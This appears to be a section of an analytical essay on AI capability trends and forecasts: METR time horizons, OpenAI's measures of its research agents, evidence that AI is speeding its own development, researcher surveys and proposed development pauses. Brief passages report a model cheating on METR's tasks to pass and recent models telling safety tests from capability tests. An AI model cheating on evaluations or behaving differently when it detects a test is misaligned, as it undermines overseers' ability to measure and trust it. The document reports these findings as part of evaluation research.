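Outside investigators could improve the count. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine its records and question its employees, including about periods with no known incidents. METR may find cases that the company missed or judged too leniently. It can't see what people do with models that run on their own computers, because no developer has records of that use.

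## Trends, surveys and forecasts

AI's abilities on software tasks with checkable answers are growing fast enough that an assessment can be out of date within months. In March 2025, the best public model could complete, about half the time, a task that would take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026, that task length had risen to as much as 27 hours. However, AI companies' records of their own research show agents succeeding at much shorter tasks. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress.

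### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, which is to examine Anthropic's records, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so it indicates how difficult the task is rather than how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

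METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. We can write it as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent.

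An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a horizon of 17.4 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* also reports that it would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of only 3.1 hours. Those two figures make b about 0.8. On that curve, the model has a 91 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task, but it reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of three or four minutes. The 99 per cent figure is a rough extrapolation, because METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, which it would need many more short tasks to measure.

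Even when a model has a success rate of 50 per cent, an attacker can't necessarily get any result by trying a few times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could therefore have raised its share of completed tasks to about two-thirds, but not much further.

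### From one hour to 27

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which used 170 tasks and estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

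Small differences in doubling time matter a good deal once they compound. The last column shows how long a 27-hour horizon would be after another year.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year from now |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 89 hours |
| 129 days (an earlier METR fit) | 7-fold | 190 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 270 hours |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 460 hours |

At the November rate, models would be completing tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. As a simple check, an increase from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months means a doubling every 4.2 months. That is a little slower than a doubling every 3.6 months, but the tasks changed during that period.

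Nobody knows how long the trend will last. METR fits an exponential curve because, for models up to March 2025, it matched the data much better than a straight line did. METR has seen no slowing that would show where an S-shaped curve might level off. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so a good fit so far can't rule out a slowdown next year.

The trend is more certain than any single horizon. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the previous set took people 16 hours or more, and METR (2026) called that set "nearly saturated" in February. With so few long tasks, a few results can change a model's horizon a lot. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

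Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for this, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be as short as 12 or as long as 62. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible bias in the trend. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are.

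Cheating is a newer problem. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026, the model sometimes cheated to pass. According to Metavert, its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of the three figures reliable. This complicates the argument for both sides, since the low figure may understate what the model could do without cheating, and a model that cheats on a test may also break rules elsewhere.

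### Tidy tests and ordinary work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes how often people share METR's chart as evidence that AI will soon replace office workers. METR doesn't claim this. Its tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The human completion times are also those of newcomers to a project. Someone who already knows the project would often finish much sooner, so an eight-hour task in METR's set may take an experienced employee much less than a day.

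Automatic tests can overstate the quality of AI's work. METR's *Notas de investigación*, a Spanish-language index of its research notes, lists a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. In November, METR also gave models tasks that call for judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

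Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested models on its own office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of ability, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

Cost can also limit the use of AI agents before ability does. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement for the same cost. Below that budget, the agent is better value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a project that volunteers had already improved 82 times. By a rough estimate, human work cost $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain. The agents could spend up to $10,000 a run, and their expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,300. GPT-5.5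 and Opus 4.8 found real gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. None of the six models was among today's best.

These results support the sceptics' view that scores on tidy tests exaggerate what AI can do in a workplace. They are less reassuring about hacking, which gives fast, clear feedback and is one of the three main fields in METR's tasks. The time-horizon trend is probably a better guide to the danger from AI hacking than to how soon AI could run a company.

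### OpenAI's count of its own agents' work

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how many research tasks agents completed on their own, out of those the company's staff had given them. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's figures. The last two come from fitting METR's curve to those figures, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
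|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours completed | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours completed | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve fitted to two points gives only a rough estimate, especially at 80 per cent success, which is far outside the measured range. Still, the October horizon of 2.2 hours is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The horizon doubled about every five months, which is fast but slower than METR's trend. The task length at which the agents were reliable hardly changed.

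In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that forecasts based on METR's chart give lengths 33 to 41 times greater. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. This is a persuasive argument against handing over work without checking it, but a weaker reason for calm about misuse, since a criminal can step in when the agent gets stuck, as OpenAI's researchers do.

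The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those for starting one, and 25 per cent of those for writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports completion rates of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

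When a company measures how well AI agents do its own work, the tasks are real, but outsiders can't check the results and the tasks change. The success rate will understate progress if researchers give harder jobs to better agents, and overstate it if they learn which jobs agents can't do and stop assigning them. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

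In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI set and defined the goal, took the measurements and judged whether it had succeeded. In OpenAI's report, an AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. A person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

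OpenAI benefits from appearing to lead, so its least flattering figures are the most credible. The rise from 23 to 46 per cent is good evidence that its agents became more useful to its researchers. It doesn't measure how much AI has sped up research overall, because progress may depend on the tasks that agents still do badly.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI helps to build better AI, abilities could grow faster than past trends suggest. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help probably accounted for most of the speedup.

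Readers can't check the most important part of the argument, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the faster progress. The doubling is also in scores on well-specified tests, the kind of task on which AI improves fastest.

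The assessment still alarmed many specialists. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody will overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls such short timelines an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover. Most of them think the extreme risks are a few years away.

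The warning has some support, but the public evidence is thin. It shows that the speed of progress can change, which is a problem for step 3 of the sceptical argument, but not that faster research will keep making research faster, as an explosion would require.

### What researchers say in surveys

Sceptics often cite a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) carried out for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Seventy-six per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

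The question was whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, not when AGI would arrive or whether AI would do harm before then. A respondent who expects a new method to succeed within five years could still answer "very unlikely". Respondents could also easily disagree about what counts as scaling up a current approach, since the models of 2026 owe much of their ability to training on problems with checkable answers and to better harnesses.

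The same respondents weren't indifferent to risk, and 77 per cent of them put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, more than two decades away. Even so, depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

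Both surveys predate the results that have changed the argument most. A newer survey, from 2026, covered only 101 members of OpenAI's research staff, who were asked what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 per cent of their team's members or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. People who would make that trade must find the agents very useful, but we can't infer from their answers whether they expect AGI or think it would be safe.

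### Forecasts that have come due

Several optimistic predictions have failed. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the following year, or within two. Two years later, the leading models still scored below 1 per cent on unfamiliar games that members of the public could play. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months. That September, people still wrote most of the world's code.

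*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, also predicted faster early progress than occurred. It forecast that models would score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults. A reader commenting in August on tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, put the best score at 75 per cent. Another reader interpreted the scenario's chart as showing an 80 per cent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5.2, the best December model for which Metavert gives a figure, reached 66 minutes, and Mythos Preview was still short of four hours the following April.

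However, the same scenario may have underestimated research speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's assessment of Anthropic, Zvi says the company is several months ahead of the scenario. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That now looks too low, because if AI caused just over half of the doubling that METR estimates, its contribution was a factor of more than 1.5.

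Other cautious forecasts failed within months. Ajeya Cotra of METR had to revise month-old predictions about software agents, according to AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 expected people to stay more efficient at its games than any model, but they were wrong by September.

We can't calculate an error rate from these cases, because people remember and repeat the most striking failures. The cases suggest that a forecast can be right about one ability and badly wrong about another. Forecasts of harm can also be too high when forecasts of ability are too low. The experts predicted that 27 per cent of beginners with AI would complete the virus-making tasks, five times the share that did.

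### Forecasts that are still open

Krauss's 120 years won't be up until 2135. Other sceptical forecasts have nearer dates, but nobody can score those yet either.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 per cent. They estimated the probability of each of ten steps, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the results to get 0.4 per cent. The lowest estimate was 16 per cent, for getting the running cost below $25 an hour, but even if that step were certain, the product would rise only to 2.5 per cent. Several of the other steps depend little on how clever AI is. For example, the world would have to build cheap, capable robots in huge numbers and avoid a war, pandemic or depression serious enough to derail the work.

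That makes it a forecast about when machines will do nearly all the world's work. A reader could accept every number and still expect AI agents to break into more computer networks next year, because such attacks don't require robots or lasting peace. The outcome in 2043 won't settle which estimate was right, either. If transformative AGI hasn't arrived by then, that will be consistent with both a 1 per cent estimate and a 40 per cent one.

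Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models can't keep learning after training. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories because of the same limitation. Progress on it would be an early sign that Karpathy's estimate is too long. Khoja forecasts a 50 per cent chance that a model will score at least 95 on the AGI scale by the end of 2028. GPT-5 scored 57 in 2025, and someone will have to grade the newer models to check the forecast.

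In February 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa published a simple model in which AI automates 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Christiano's six months end in May 2027, but he wouldn't be refuted if what he forecast hasn't happened by then, because he said "a reasonable chance" without giving a number. Forecasts like Khoja's are more useful because they give a date, a probability and a result that somebody can look up.

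### How official assessments cope with the lag

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), published in February, said that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Two months later, Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent horizon of 3.1 hours. At METR's current rate, horizons would have grown about sevenfold in the ten months since the report came out. Its broader conclusions, such as how uneven AI's abilities are, have held up much better than its figures.

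Its organisers anticipated the problem and published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, between the first and second annual reports. Updates help the report keep up with new results, but they can only include what somebody has already measured. METR says one evaluation typically takes at least a week or two, and it doesn't have time to test every model. When Metavert consulted METR's table in October 2026, the last logged update was five months old and every newer leading model was missing.

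Testing models sooner wouldn't stop them from recognising tests. METR's index of notes describes a November experiment with 19 tests of whether models behave well and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the test environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

Another response is to slow AI development. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on companies to do so voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90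 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The wait is a reasonable length, judging by recent work. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 77 days, so a study of that depth would fit within it. OpenAI took almost two months to discover the Medicare breach, and a similar delay would leave little time to act. On METR's trend, time horizons grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in 60 to 90 days, so the rule would give assessors time to study one model without halting progress for long.

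Delaying one model may also shift work to others. When OpenAI restricted experiments with Astra in August for security reasons, the computing power it devoted to such models fell by 59 per cent in a week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. If those weaker models could still do much of the research, the delay would slow development less than its length suggests.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to protect itself from competitors. The objection has some force against the requirements for assessments and in-house evaluators, which a company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford more easily than a new rival can. It is weaker against the wait, which would most hold back whichever company had the strongest model. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict of interest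 by having someone other than the leading companies decide which models count as "much stronger".
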